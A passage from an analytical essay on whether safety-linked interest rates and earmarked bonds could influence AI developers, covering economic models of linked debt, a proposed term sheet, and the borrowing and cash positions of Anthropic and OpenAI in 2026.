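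The draft also doesn't commit the developer to trying to meet its targets. A model clause from The Chancery Lane Project, which publishes climate-related contract terms, commits the borrower to using its best efforts, or all reasonable efforts, to reach its targets. Under such a clause, a developer that budgeted for the higher interest instead of trying to reach its targets would be in breach.

### Whether the rate reaches the person who decides

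The company pays the interest, but its managers decide when to release a model. In *Sustainability-Linked Debt and ESG Executive Compensation*, a Kobe University discussion paper, Adachi-Sato and Osano (2026) examine how an interest rate could affect a manager's behavior, and when a company that can link its manager's pay to social results also needs to link its debt to those results.

In their model, an owner with no money of her own borrows from investors who dislike social harm to varying degrees, then hires a manager to run a project that succeeds with probability δ. The manager chooses an effort level, a, that nobody else can observe. Effort raises the profit from a successful project, and each unit adds ζ to the chance of avoiding harm, but it has a personal cost to the manager, c(a).

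If the project succeeds, the manager's pay is w₀ without harm and w₁ with harm. The debt repays r₀ per dollar without harm and r₁ with it. When r₀ and r₁ are equal, the debt is an ordinary fixed-rate bond or loan, and when they differ, it is performance-linked. The manager increases his effort until one more unit would cost him as much as he expects to gain from it:

c′(a) = δζ(w₀ − w₁)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side depends on the gap in the manager's pay, not on r₀ or r₁. If the cost of effort rises with its square, doubling the pay gap doubles the effort. Doubling the gap in the debt repayments affects the manager only if it leads the owner to change the manager's pay.

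Investors respond to the average repayment. Suppose the chance of avoiding harm is 80%, and the debt repays $1.05 per dollar without harm and $1.10 with it. The average is 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 1.10, or $1.06, so a fixed repayment of $1.06 would attract the same investors. A fixed rate is therefore enough if the owner can use pay to get the effort she wants from the manager, and the project earns enough when it succeeds to cover both the debt and that pay. The table shows when Adachi-Sato and Osano find that this holds.

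| Type of borrowing | Owner fixes the manager's pay terms before borrowing | Owner sets pay terms after borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Public debt, no outside shock | Fixed rate is enough | Fixed rate is enough |
| Private debt negotiated with a fund, no outside shock | Fixed rate is enough | Linked debt needed |
| Either type, with an outside shock after the borrowing | Fixed rate is enough | Linked debt needed |

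In the private market, the interest rate can affect the manager indirectly, through the owner who sets the manager's pay. A fund that lends on behalf of socially responsible investors would like that pay to depend strongly on avoiding harm. The owner has less reason to consider the fund's wishes if she sets the pay only after she has the money. But if she has borrowed an amount B and must repay more after harm, each extra unit of the manager's effort saves her an expected δζ(r₁ − r₀)B in repayments, which gives her a reason to pay for more effort.

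AI developers face frequent outside shocks, such as a competitor's release or a new law. If a developer's board can also rewrite executive bonuses at any time, the developer belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, where linked debt has a role. Adachi-Sato and Osano treat the ability to commit to pay terms as a sign of strong governance, so their results support a safety-linked rate mainly for weakly governed developers. Lenders to a well-governed developer could instead require it to tie executives' bonuses to safety and keep those terms for the life of the loan. In the model, the lenders could then charge an ordinary fixed rate.

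The model assumes that the same effort raises profit and prevents harm. That might be true of fixing a security flaw that worries customers, but delaying a profitable release prevents harm by giving up revenue, and such decisions are the main reason for wanting a company-wide rate. The model also assumes that the manager has no stake in the company. A founder who owns a large part of a developer may care much more about the value of the shares than about a bonus.

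The evidence from existing loans is not encouraging. Adachi-Sato and Osano cite two studies, Kim and colleagues (2025) and Du and colleagues (2023), that found borrowers' social and environmental performance did not improve significantly after they took out linked loans. They suggest that some of these borrowers were well-governed companies that did not need the link. The loans may also have been badly designed. A third study they cite found that linked loans often used unimportant indicators and weak targets, and a fourth found that environmental ratings improved more where the indicators were of high quality.

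### Investors who reward safer developers

*AI Governance through Markets* argues that investors can reward safety without any special clause. The paper calls due diligence, the investigation investors do before committing money, "both a carrot and a stick" because it favors companies that combine low risk with attractive returns. A developer that reduced its risks could attract more capital and borrow on better terms, which would give its competitors a reason to copy it.

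The paper expresses this in a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment, E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. For example, an investor with a λ of 0.5 might compare two developers, each with an expected return of $10 billion. If σ(X) is $4 billion for the reckless developer and $2 billion for the careful one, the investor values the reckless developer at $8 billion and the careful one at $9 billion, despite their equal expected returns.

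An investor using this formula counts only the risks to the investor's own return. According to the paper, harm to other people is left out unless someone deliberately adds it. If a developer's model helped cause a disaster and the developer escaped liability, the investor might lose very little. A safety-linked rate can cover this kind of harm because the contract specifies what raises the rate. But lenders who offer a discount for preventing harm to strangers give up income, so they or their clients would have to care about safety for its own sake.

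Ordinary credit pricing already reflects some safety risk. A worked example from the Chancery Lane Project has a margin of 0.50% for a company rated BBB+ or better and 1.35% for one rated below BBB−. If lawsuits over poor safety lowered a developer's credit rating, its interest on such a loan would rise even without a safety clause.

Customers may provide a similar incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to businesses. Unsafe AI costs these businesses money, so the provider can charge more for a safer product, and competition among the businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. Audits and fines increase that investment further without public funding, though they also reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. A safety-linked margin would work somewhat like a small fine, set by an audit and paid to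 lenders.

*AI Governance through Markets* uses the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as its main example of investor pressure. The spill cost BP $65 billion in cleanup and legal settlements and reduced its market value by $105 billion, or 55%. The paper credits investors with forcing BP to disclose more about its risks and improve its safety procedures. But that pressure came after the spill, so the case is good evidence that investors punish disasters but much weaker evidence that they prevent them. A loan with yearly observation dates would at least make lenders look at the developer's safety record before something went wrong.

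The paper also explains how a market for safety could reward companies for merely appearing safe. Funds that invest on environmental and social grounds use inconsistent measures, which makes companies hard to compare and encourages superficial compliance. To avoid similar "safety washing" in AI, the paper proposes standard disclosures, such as each developer's quarterly spending on computing for safety work, for training and for running its models.

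Safety-linked loans could easily make developers' safety records harder to compare. If each developer negotiated its own indicators with its own banks, one might earn a discount for meeting a hard target and another for meeting an easy one, and both could advertise a safety-linked loan. The draft clause requires the developer to publish its results, but readers could compare two developers only if their loans used the same definitions.

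## The case for combining an earmark with a safety-linked rate

A single bond could set aside $1 billion for safety work and charge the developer more interest if it released a model that had failed its tests. The earmark would pay for the tests, and the rate would give the developer a reason to act on the results.

The economists Adelina Barbalau and Federica Zeni find that how much it costs the borrower to manipulate its reported results determines when a mixture like this beats a plain green bond or a plain linked bond.

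### Barbalau and Zeni's model

In the newer version of the model, *The Optimal Design of Green Debt* (Barbalau, 2025), an investor who cares about the environment lends to a firm that cares only about profit. The firm can cut its emissions through tangible projects that the investor can confirm, such as solar panels, or through effort that is hard to inspect, such as using less energy from day to day. The firm then reports its results, and it may be able to inflate them.

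Barbalau and Zeni summarize the results in a blog post for the ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute:

| Manipulating the report is | Best contract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Linked debt | The reported result reflects both projects and effort, so paying for it rewards both |
| Free | Earmarked debt | Nobody can trust the report, so the investor pays only for projects it can confirm |
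| Possible at a cost | A mixture | A results payment encourages effort, and a project payment directs the money to the right projects |

An earlier version, by Barbalau and Zeni (2021), *The Optimal Design of Green Securities*, compares three ready-made contracts (ordinary debt, a green bond and a linked bond) and has no mixture, but it shows how manipulation spoils a linked bond. A firm borrows $1 for a project with a certain return, and can pay extra to make the project green. The environmental benefit is

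g = a + σz

Here a is the scale of the green investment, which costs the firm θa²/2. The investor can pay to verify it. The random term z averages zero, and only the firm learns its value, some time after borrowing. A larger σ makes the benefit harder for outsiders to assess. The investor values a dollar of environmental benefit as much as a dollar of cash.

A firm that sells a green bond pays a fee to certify its commitment to a project, and the investor accepts a lower interest rate in return. But the firm commits before it learns the project's benefit, so it may be stuck with a project that turns out badly. With a linked bond, the firm can learn the benefit before it decides. The interest rate falls by the amount of the benefit it reports, so it goes ahead only if the project is worthwhile. If the firm can't misreport the benefit, it makes the same choices as a perfectly informed planner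 and always prefers the linked bond.

If the firm can misreport, it reports z + d instead of z, at a cost of ψd²/2. Each unit of d raises the reported benefit by σ, so the firm chooses d = σ/ψ. With σ = 1 and ψ = 2, for example, d is 0.5. If the firm is sure to carry out the project, the false report cuts its interest by 0.5. But the investor expects this and raises the base rate by 0.5, so the firm loses the 0.25 it spent on the manipulation. It would do better by promising to report honestly, but it can't make that promise believable. When ψ is low enough, the firm prefers a green bond, or ordinary debt if certification costs too much.

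### What the choice of debt reveals about the borrower

Barbalau and Zeni also assume that firms differ, and that those best at producing environmental benefits find manipulation hardest. If investors could tell firms apart, the best would sell linked bonds at a low base rate. When investors can't, every seller of linked bonds pays a rate that reflects the group's average manipulation, so firms that manipulate less subsidize those that manipulate more. The best firms then switch to green bonds, because a certified commitment shows investors what they plan to do. In a later abstract of the paper, Barbalau and Zeni (2024) write that the firms left selling linked debt "seek to profit from manipulation".

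Barbalau and Zeni studied 661 companies that issued 1,847 green or linked securities between 2017 and 2021. Companies that issued linked debt emitted more greenhouse gas per dollar of assets. These companies' overall sustainability scores also tended to be high relative to their environmental management systems, which Barbalau and Zeni treat as a sign of greenwashing. Linked bonds had lower credit ratings than green bonds.

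The evidence on yields is much weaker. Barbalau and Zeni matched 368 bonds with similar conventional bonds from the same issuers. Measured against those matches and adjusted for the issuers' credit ratings, yields were about 30 basis points higher on linked bonds than on green bonds. Only 29 of the 368 were linked bonds, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Without the ratings adjustment, the gap was 6 basis points, which could easily be chance.

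If AI lenders reasoned the same way, they would suspect that a developer offering only a safety-linked rate had picked the contract it could manipulate. Adding an earmark with outside certification would be a costly signal that the developer was serious. The 2021 paper doesn't test a combined bond, but when it considers firms that finance several projects with separate contracts, the best firms fund at least one project with a green bond.

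### A worked illustration

This simplified example is not from Barbalau and Zeni. Suppose a developer can make a real safety improvement of size e at a cost of e²/2, and can fake an improvement of size m at a cost of km²/2, so a higher k makes faking more expensive. The lenders see only the total, e + m, and cut the developer's interest by b for each unit of it. Each unit of real improvement is worth 1 to the lenders.

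The developer maximizes b(e + m) − e²/2 − km²/2, so it chooses e = b and m = b/k. The interest cut only moves money between the two sides, so their joint gain is the real improvement minus the cost of effort and faking:

b − b²/2 − b²/(2k)

This is largest when b = k/(1 + k).

| Cost of faking, k | Best reward, b | Real improvement | Faked improvement | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
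| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The developer reports an improvement of 1 every time, so lenders who saw only the reports couldn't tell a real improvement of 0.2 from one of 0.8. A stronger reward doesn't fix this. If the lenders paid the full value of 1 per unit when k was 0.25, the developer would fake four units for every real one, and the developer and lenders together would lose 1.5.

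The developer can also take on a research project of size p, which costs p²/2 and is again worth 1 per unit. The project can't be faked because an auditor can inspect it, so an earmark can safely pay its full value. The developer then chooses p = 1, and the joint gain is 0.5. With only a linked rate, the developer gets the same reward b for everything it reports, including the project, and the best b is 2k/(1 + 2k). A combined contract pays the project's full value and uses the weaker reward from the first table for everything else.

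| Cost of faking, k | Joint gain, linked rate only | Joint gain, earmark only | Joint gain, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The combined contract always does better than either simple contract, but sometimes by very little. Its advantage over the better of the two peaks at about 0.17, when k is 0.5. At k = 4 it beats the linked rate by 0.01, which even a small extra auditing cost would cancel.

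Lenders would also have to guess k. If they set b at 0.5, believing k was 1 when it was really 0.25, the developer would spend 0.5 on faking to produce a real improvement of 0.5. After the cost of the real effort, the linked part of the contract would lose 0.125. The opposite mistake, setting b at 0.2 when k is 1, still gains 0.16 of a possible 0.25. Lenders who don't know how easily a developer can manipulate its results should therefore start with a small change in the rate.

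### Verbund's bond

In 2021, the Austrian electricity company Verbund sold what it describes as the world's first green and sustainability-linked bond. The bond's prospectus (Verbund, 2021) sets two company-wide targets for 31 December 2032. Verbund must add 2,000 megawatts of renewable generating capacity to the 8,687 it had at the end of 2020, and it must add 12,000 megavolt-amperes of transformer capacity to its existing 30,810. If it misses either target, the coupon rises from 0.90% to 1.15% for the rest of the bond's life. That would cost €1.25 million a year, up to €10 million in total, compared with €90 million in ordinary interest over 20 years.

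The generation target is only modestly ambitious. It requires growth of about 1.7% a year, while the forecast for northern Europe was about 1.5%. Growth at the forecast rate would add roughly 1,700 of the 2,000 megawatts.

*Verbund issues world’s first bond combining Use-of-Proceeds earmarking and KPI-linking mechanism*, an analysis by the French bank Natixis, reports orders for four times the amount on offer. Verbund's *Innovative EU taxonomy aligned “Green and Sustainability-linked Bond” was successfully placed* reports that sustainability-focused investors made up more than 90% of the final order book, though Verbund had given them preference. In IFR's *Verbund breaks new ground in ESG financing*, one commentator says the earmark mattered most to investors because it shows how the issuer spends its money.

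Verbund's *Green Bond Impact Report 2025* (2026) says the company has spent the proceeds on a German hydropower plant and Austrian high-voltage lines. ISS-Corporate's *Report Review*, an outside assessment, finds that progress on the targets is in line with the original commitments. Nobody will know until the end of 2032 whether Verbund has to pay the higher coupon.

The ECGI post presents Verbund's bond as an example of the mixture the theory recommends, but it fits only partly. In the model, the linked payment rewards effort that investors can't easily see. Verbund's targets cover power plants and transformers, which anyone can inspect, and the earmarked money went into similar equipment. So the linked rate mostly gives Verbund another reason to build, and the bond provides little evidence on whether a rate can reward good conduct.

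### Why there are so few

Barbalau and Zeni attribute the shortage of combined bonds to the cost and complexity of contracting, monitoring and reporting on both the use of the money and the borrower's performance. According to Natixis, linked bonds appeal partly to companies that lack enough green projects to fill a green bond or want less paperwork. A combined bond offers neither advantage. Some companies have written financing frameworks that allow both green and linked debt, then used only one. In 2021, Natixis gave the example of Voltalia, a renewable energy company that had sold only green debt under its framework.

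Verbund went back to separate contracts for the earmark and the linked rate. In 2023 it agreed a €1 billion credit line with a margin linked to the same or very similar indicators, and in 2024 it sold an ordinary green bond. Its 2026 green bond, worth €700 million, has a fixed coupon of 3.375%, according to White & Case, the law firm that advised on it. Verbund still has both earmarked and linked debt, but different lenders hold each kind.

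ICMA has also published guidelines for bonds that finance sustainability-linked loans. A bank sells the bond and promises to use the money for loans whose rates depend on the borrowers' results. Barbalau and Zeni see the guidelines as a move toward hybrid debt. For AI safety, though, the earmark would bind only the bank, so a developer could spend its whole loan on chips and none on research. Such a bond could still be useful, because a bank that lent to several developers could require the same indicators from all of them, which would make their safety records easier to compare.

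### Dividing the promises for an AI developer

A combined bond may suit an AI developer better than it suits a utility. Barbalau and Zeni suggest that utilities favor green bonds because they have plenty of tangible projects and little room to improve through effort. A developer also has tangible safety work to fund, but much of its safety depends on conduct, such as whether it waits for test results before a release.

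The earmark should cover promises that the developer keeps by spending money on things an auditor can inspect, such as computing time, staff, protection for model weights and outside grants. The interest rate should depend on conduct that takes the developer time or reduces its sales rather than requiring it to spend money. Indicators that are harder to manipulate should affect the rate more. Neither part should include a vague promise that the company's models will be "safe", because the lenders couldn't check it. The term sheet below applies these rules to a $1 billion bond, using the terms from the earlier draft clauses.

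| Term | Proposed content |
|---|---|
| Amount | $1 billion for five years, with a 5% coupon that the Issuer pays each 31 December |
| Earmark | Within 36 months, the Issuer spends $600 million on computing time for Eligible Safety Work (240 million Reference Accelerator-Hours at $2.50), $250 million on safety staff and the security of model weights, $100 million on outside grants, and $50 million on outside testing and record-keeping |
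| Timing | Safety teams receive at least half the hours in the first 12 months |
| Spending floor | Total safety spending over the 36 months is at least the Issuer's previously published budget plus $1 billion |
| Premature release | Coupon rises by 50 basis points if the Issuer released any model, publicly or within the Group, before it passed the published tests |
| Access to unreleased models | Coupon rises by 15 basis points if fewer than 90% of accounts have a documented need |
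| Incident reports | Coupon rises by 10 basis points if the Issuer reports fewer than 80% of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Observation dates | 31 December in each of the first four years; an increase applies to the next year's interest and then lapses |
| No double counting | No indicator measures money spent or computing time used |
| Checker | The bondholders' trustee appoints one independent Checker for both the spending and the indicators, with a public report by 30 April |
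| Withheld records | Coupon rises by 100 basis points, in place of any other increase |
| Recipient of increases | An independent research fund that neither the Issuer nor the bondholders control |
| Misspent money | The Issuer restores it within 60 days |

If the developer released a model that had failed the tests the earmark paid for, it would owe an extra $5 million the following year, whereas under a plain earmarked bond it would owe nothing extra. If it failed all three indicators in all four years, it would pay an extra $30 million, or 12% of the ordinary interest.

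The release indicator gets the largest increase because the date of a public release is hard to hide, although an internal release is easier to disguise. Incident reporting gets the smallest because the developer decides when an incident counts as discovered. The sizes of these increases are guesses, and a lender would need evidence on how easily developers can manipulate each measure before making the increases larger.

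Natixis notes that Verbund had three years to spend the money but nearly twelve to meet its targets. Under the term sheet, both checks start in the first year, so that lenders learn about the developer's conduct while the earmarked work is still under way. Natixis also reports that some investors dislike earning more when a borrower misses its targets, and that a payment to a third party is one alternative. The extra interest therefore goes to a research fund. Bondholders would then have no financial reason to challenge a false report, so the fund would need its own right to sue.

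### Twice the monitoring and two sets of loopholes

One objection to a combined bond is that someone must verify both that the funded projects count as safety research and that the developer reported its incidents on time. The bond also keeps the weaknesses of both designs, because the developer can charge work it had already planned to the earmark and manipulate the indicators that set the interest rate.

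Monitoring both the earmark and the rate probably costs well under twice as much as monitoring one. One audit firm reviews both Verbund's spending on its green bond projects and its progress on the indicators, and Verbund publishes the results in a single report. The review gives only "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit, and a developer would need a more thorough one. But the same records would often serve both purposes. The logs that show how many hours of computing safety teams received would also help show when the developer started running a new model, and whether the model had passed its tests by then.

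The earmark can also pay for better measurement. In the illustration, raising k from 0.25 to 1 increases the combined contract's gain from 0.60 to 0.75, so it would be worth spending up to 0.15 on outside testers and tamper-resistant records. The term sheet sets aside $50 million for this, while a plain linked bond doesn't guarantee any money for it.

The case for combining the two is weaker on loopholes. A rate tied to the whole company's safety performance offers some protection if the developer uses the cash freed by the earmark to rush out a dangerous model, but it doesn't ensure that the earmark pays for research the developer wouldn't have funded anyway. The spending floor tries to do that, but it depends on an honest baseline. The earmark doesn't make the indicators harder to manipulate unless the money goes to measurement.

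Investors may also pay too much for the linked part. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2026) finds that linked bonds that were overpriced at issue lost value afterwards, and that stock markets reacted more favorably to large, overpriced issues, which suggests a transfer of wealth from bondholders to shareholders. Mispricing was also greater among companies with better sustainability ratings, so a developer with a good reputation for safety might be able to sell easy targets at a high price. The paper nonetheless concludes that linked bonds significantly influence companies' efforts to cut emissions.

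Combining the two could make this worse. Natixis notes that green funds find a combined bond easier to buy than a purely linked one because they already know how to assess an earmark. A fund could approve a safety bond for its research budget and barely look at the targets. If the developer instead sold an earmarked bond and took out a linked loan, as Verbund now does, lenders would have to judge each separately. But the developer could then repay the linked loan early and keep the earmarked bond, so the bond would need a clause requiring the developer to replace the loan with one that has terms at least as strict.

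## The case that neither kind of debt can influence AI developers

Every contract described so far depends on a developer wanting the lenders' money enough to accept their terms. That is doubtful for the leading developers in late 2026, because they have plenty of other money and other companies owe much of the debt that pays for their chips.

### How Anthropic borrows

In May 2025 Anthropic obtained a five-year, $2.5 billion revolving credit line from seven banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025). In September 2026 a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley raised the line to $15 billion for another five years, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

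The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the loan's margin depends on Anthropic's credit rating, ranging from 0.75% for an A rating to 1.25% for BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The banks also hold guarantees and claims on collateral, which they must give up if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. The article mentions no term that depends on safety, though a reporter might have left out a clause worth a few basis points.

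The debt for Anthropic's chips is much larger, and Anthropic doesn't owe it directly. The lenders finance special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The first, Big Sky, raised $35 billion to buy chips that Google designs with Broadcom. A second, announced on 26 October 2026, will spend $63 billion on Broadcom chips and networking equipment, with deliveries starting in 2027. The table combines figures from The Business Times and Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

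| Source of money | Amount | Who owes it | Protection for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit line, September 2026 | Up to $15 billion | Anthropic | Guarantees and collateral until Anthropic is investment grade |
| Notes held by Amazon, June 2026 | $6.2 billion | Anthropic | Amazon can take shares instead of cash |
| First chip vehicle | $35 billion | The vehicle | Chips, plus up to $29 billion from Broadcom |
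| Second chip vehicle | $63 billion | The vehicle | Chips, plus about $43.5 billion from Broadcom |
| Optional notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google | Up to $77 billion, not yet borrowed | Anthropic | Lenders could take shares instead of cash |

Anthropic also has a great deal of cash. The blog thezvi quotes the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments on 30 June 2026. The company then listed its shares on 19 November and expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The total is about $211 billion, not counting what the company has earned or spent since June. The credit line equals about 7% of that.

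Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, although it can cancel some of them. So it may well need to borrow heavily later, but it has little need to draw on a bank loan now.

### How OpenAI borrows

OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line in October 2024, with an option to add $2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. Bank of America joined the existing lenders in July 2026 with $520 million, which a source told Reuters was the bank's first loan to OpenAI (*BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, 2026). Mint's *Anthropic may expand credit line beyond $10 billion* put the total at more than $5 billion in August and described the credit line as undrawn.

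Other companies borrow to build the data centers that OpenAI uses. Oracle, which builds some of them, said in November 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, about half of it debt, and that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. If Oracle's lenders linked its interest rate to safety, Oracle would pay the penalty for OpenAI's conduct. Oracle doesn't decide when OpenAI releases a model, so the penalty would influence OpenAI only if Oracle's contract with it let Oracle pass the cost on.

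### What a penalty would cost

If Anthropic had drawn its full $15 billion and the loan had the market's usual step-up of 25 basis points, missing the target would cost it $37.5 million a year. Under the draft loan clause tied to a developer's safety record, missing all three targets would add 20 basis points, or $30 million a year.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The 25-point penalty over half a year is $18.75 million, or about 0.1% of that revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash over the same six months, so a week's interest would roughly cover a full year's penalty.

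If Anthropic hadn't drawn on its credit line, the penalty would be close to zero, because the margin applies only to borrowed money. Banks normally charge a small fee for keeping an undrawn line available, and a contract could adjust that fee too. An increase of one basis point on $15 billion would cost $1.5 million a year.

| Debt with a 25-basis-point step-up | Amount drawn | Extra interest per year |
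|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's credit line as of August 2026 | $0 | $0 |
| The same line, fully drawn | About $5 billion | $12.5 million |
| Anthropic's credit line, fully drawn | $15 billion | $37.5 million |
| Anthropic's two chip vehicles, fully drawn | $98 billion | $245 million |

Delaying a model costs far more than most of these sums. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each week of delay would cost $130 million. A four-week delay would cost $520 million, 14 times the yearly penalty on the credit line. A developer that weighed only the lost sales against the penalty would pay the penalty rather than wait more than about two days.

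Lost revenue somewhat overstates the loss, because some customers would buy later and serving customers costs money. According to thezvi, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%. At that margin, the four-week delay would cost about $57 million in profit, which a step-up of 38 basis points on a fully drawn line would offset. But Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it is used, so a lost sale probably reduces profit by far more than 11% of the sale price. If the whole $520 million in lost revenue were lost profit, the step-up would have to be almost 350 basis points.

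Lenders could have more influence through the chip vehicles, since these have more debt. They could require the leases to include a rent increase for Anthropic after a safety failure. An increase of 25 basis points would cost Anthropic $245 million a year once the vehicles had borrowed the full amount, nearly half the cost of the four-week delay.

Anthropic does not need earmarked debt to fund $1 billion of safety research, because it has more than 200 times that amount. Thezvi reports that the company's junior debt, which ranks behind its other debt, trades at a yield of around 8.5%. At that rate, a $1 billion safety bond would cost about $85 million a year. A government that wanted more safety research could instead offer tax credits with a spending floor. An earmarked bond might still be useful because its contract commits the developer to spend the money on safety, but a developer willing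 to make that commitment could do so without borrowing.

This argument is weaker for smaller developers. In October 2026, Morgan Stanley analysts told clients that higher borrowing costs were dividing the AI industry by credit quality, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). They judged that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could withstand those costs. A startup that could not get another loan would have to take a safety clause much more seriously than Anthropic would, though its models would probably be less powerful.

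### Why lenders might not ask for safety terms

The lenders to the chip vehicles have little reason to study Anthropic's safety practices, because they can recover their money in other ways. The second vehicle has about $43.5 billion of first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the chips. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley, which arranged the financing, announced that Broadcom would support the chips' resale value up to the same amount.

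If Anthropic stopped paying rent while all the debt was outstanding, and the chips sold for only $25 billion, the first-lien lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the missing $18.5 billion. The lenders behind them, who might have supplied the other $19.5 billion, would get nothing. So most of the money in the vehicle comes from lenders who would lose money only if Anthropic and Broadcom both failed to pay.

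Broadcom therefore has a better reason than the senior lenders to care about Anthropic's safety. Its support for the two vehicles could reach $72.5 billion. But Broadcom also profits from the chips that the vehicles buy, and a strict safety clause might send Anthropic to another supplier. Khaleej Times reports that Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short period.

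Banks that lend to Anthropic directly have another reason to be accommodating. In August 2026 Anthropic asked the most active banks in its credit line to commit about $1.25 billion each. Banks competed for places because they hoped to win roles in the share sale, according to CNA's *Anthropic's pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports*. A bank that lent the full $1.25 billion at a margin of 0.75% would earn about $9.4 million a year before costs, and no margin if Anthropic didn't draw on the credit line. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, so an assumed fee of 1% would give the banks $813 million to share.

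A bank that demanded access to Anthropic's incident records would have risked the larger sum to protect the smaller one. The share sale is now over, but the same banks will presumably want to sell Anthropic's bonds. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds within days of its own listing in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX seeks at least $32 billion in debt sale*.

Lenders have already struggled to get much more ordinary information from Anthropic. While investors were considering the first chip vehicle, Semafor reported that the company had resisted sharing financial details with some of them. The report concerned $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom did not backstop, so buyers would depend entirely on Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said that some lenders turned down the deal because they had not received a detailed look at the company's numbers, although such disclosure is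 standard. Anthropic did not comment.

The vehicle raised its money anyway. If Anthropic could borrow without showing lenders its accounts, lenders would have struggled to obtain its safety records. But some investors did refuse to lend, and Anthropic has since had to publish its finances to sell shares. Safety clauses might also become normal if a securities regulator or a large group of investors insisted on them.

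Pressure from investors may have little effect on Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a single special share. Thezvi, summarizing the prospectus, writes that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to improve its models. After the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei made a stronger promise, that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires. A loan penalty of $37.5 million a year is unnecessary if he keeps that promise and unlikely to change his mind if competition makes him break it.

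### What lenders stand to lose

Lenders do have a reason to care about safety that shareholders lack. A lender can earn only the agreed interest but can lose the whole loan, so it dislikes gambles that shareholders might welcome. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and owes $20 billion. Rushing a release gives it an 80% chance of being worth $150 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it worth $10 billion.

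| | Careful release | Rushed, no disaster | Rushed, disaster | Average if rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100 billion | $150 billion | $10 billion | $122 billion |
| Lenders' share | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Shareholders' share | $80 billion | $130 billion | $0 | $104 billion |

Rushing earns the shareholders $24 billion on average and costs the lenders $2 billion. The lenders would pay something to prevent rushing, and a loan contract is one of the few places where they can ask the developer not to rush.

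The banks' exposure to Anthropic is small, however, compared with the company's market value, which was around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If a disaster destroyed 95% of that value, the company would still be worth $100 billion, more than six times its credit line. Cloud providers and the owners of leased chips would also have large claims, so the banks could still lose money, but only in an enormous disaster.

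Some of Anthropic's lenders, such as Amazon, can convert their notes into shares, so they benefit when the company's value rises. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, because a higher share price makes the notes more valuable to their holders. An investor with that much to gain from growth is unlikely to demand a clause that penalizes a fast release.

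This could change if developers borrowed more. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that bankers are pressing both companies to get investment-grade ratings quickly, which would let them sell bonds to insurance companies and pension funds. Anthropic has warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expected. The companies' ratings are still unsettled. Thezvi gives Anthropic's bonds a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade, but The Business Times reported in October that the three main agencies had not yet published ratings.

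An investment-grade rating would also remove the collateral behind Anthropic's credit line, so the banks would depend more on the company's general health. If Anthropic sold $100 billion of unsecured bonds, a 25-basis-point penalty would cost it $250 million a year, enough to matter in some release decisions. Lenders are already more cautious. The Daily Upside reports that the AI industry raised $300 billion in high-grade debt in 2026 by late October, about three times the total for 2025. In September investors bought more than $9 billion a week of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, on bonds linked to seven technology companies including Broadcom, up from $2 billion a week in July.

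Worried lenders usually ask for protection against every kind of loss, such as more collateral or a higher interest rate, before they ask for terms about one particular risk. A portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management told The Business Times that Anthropic's rating would depend on its spending commitments, its short operating history and the circular relationships with its business partners. He did not mention its safety record. Yet the prospectus discloses safety risks to lenders. Of its 335 pages, 94 cover risks to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

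### Safety that customers already pay for

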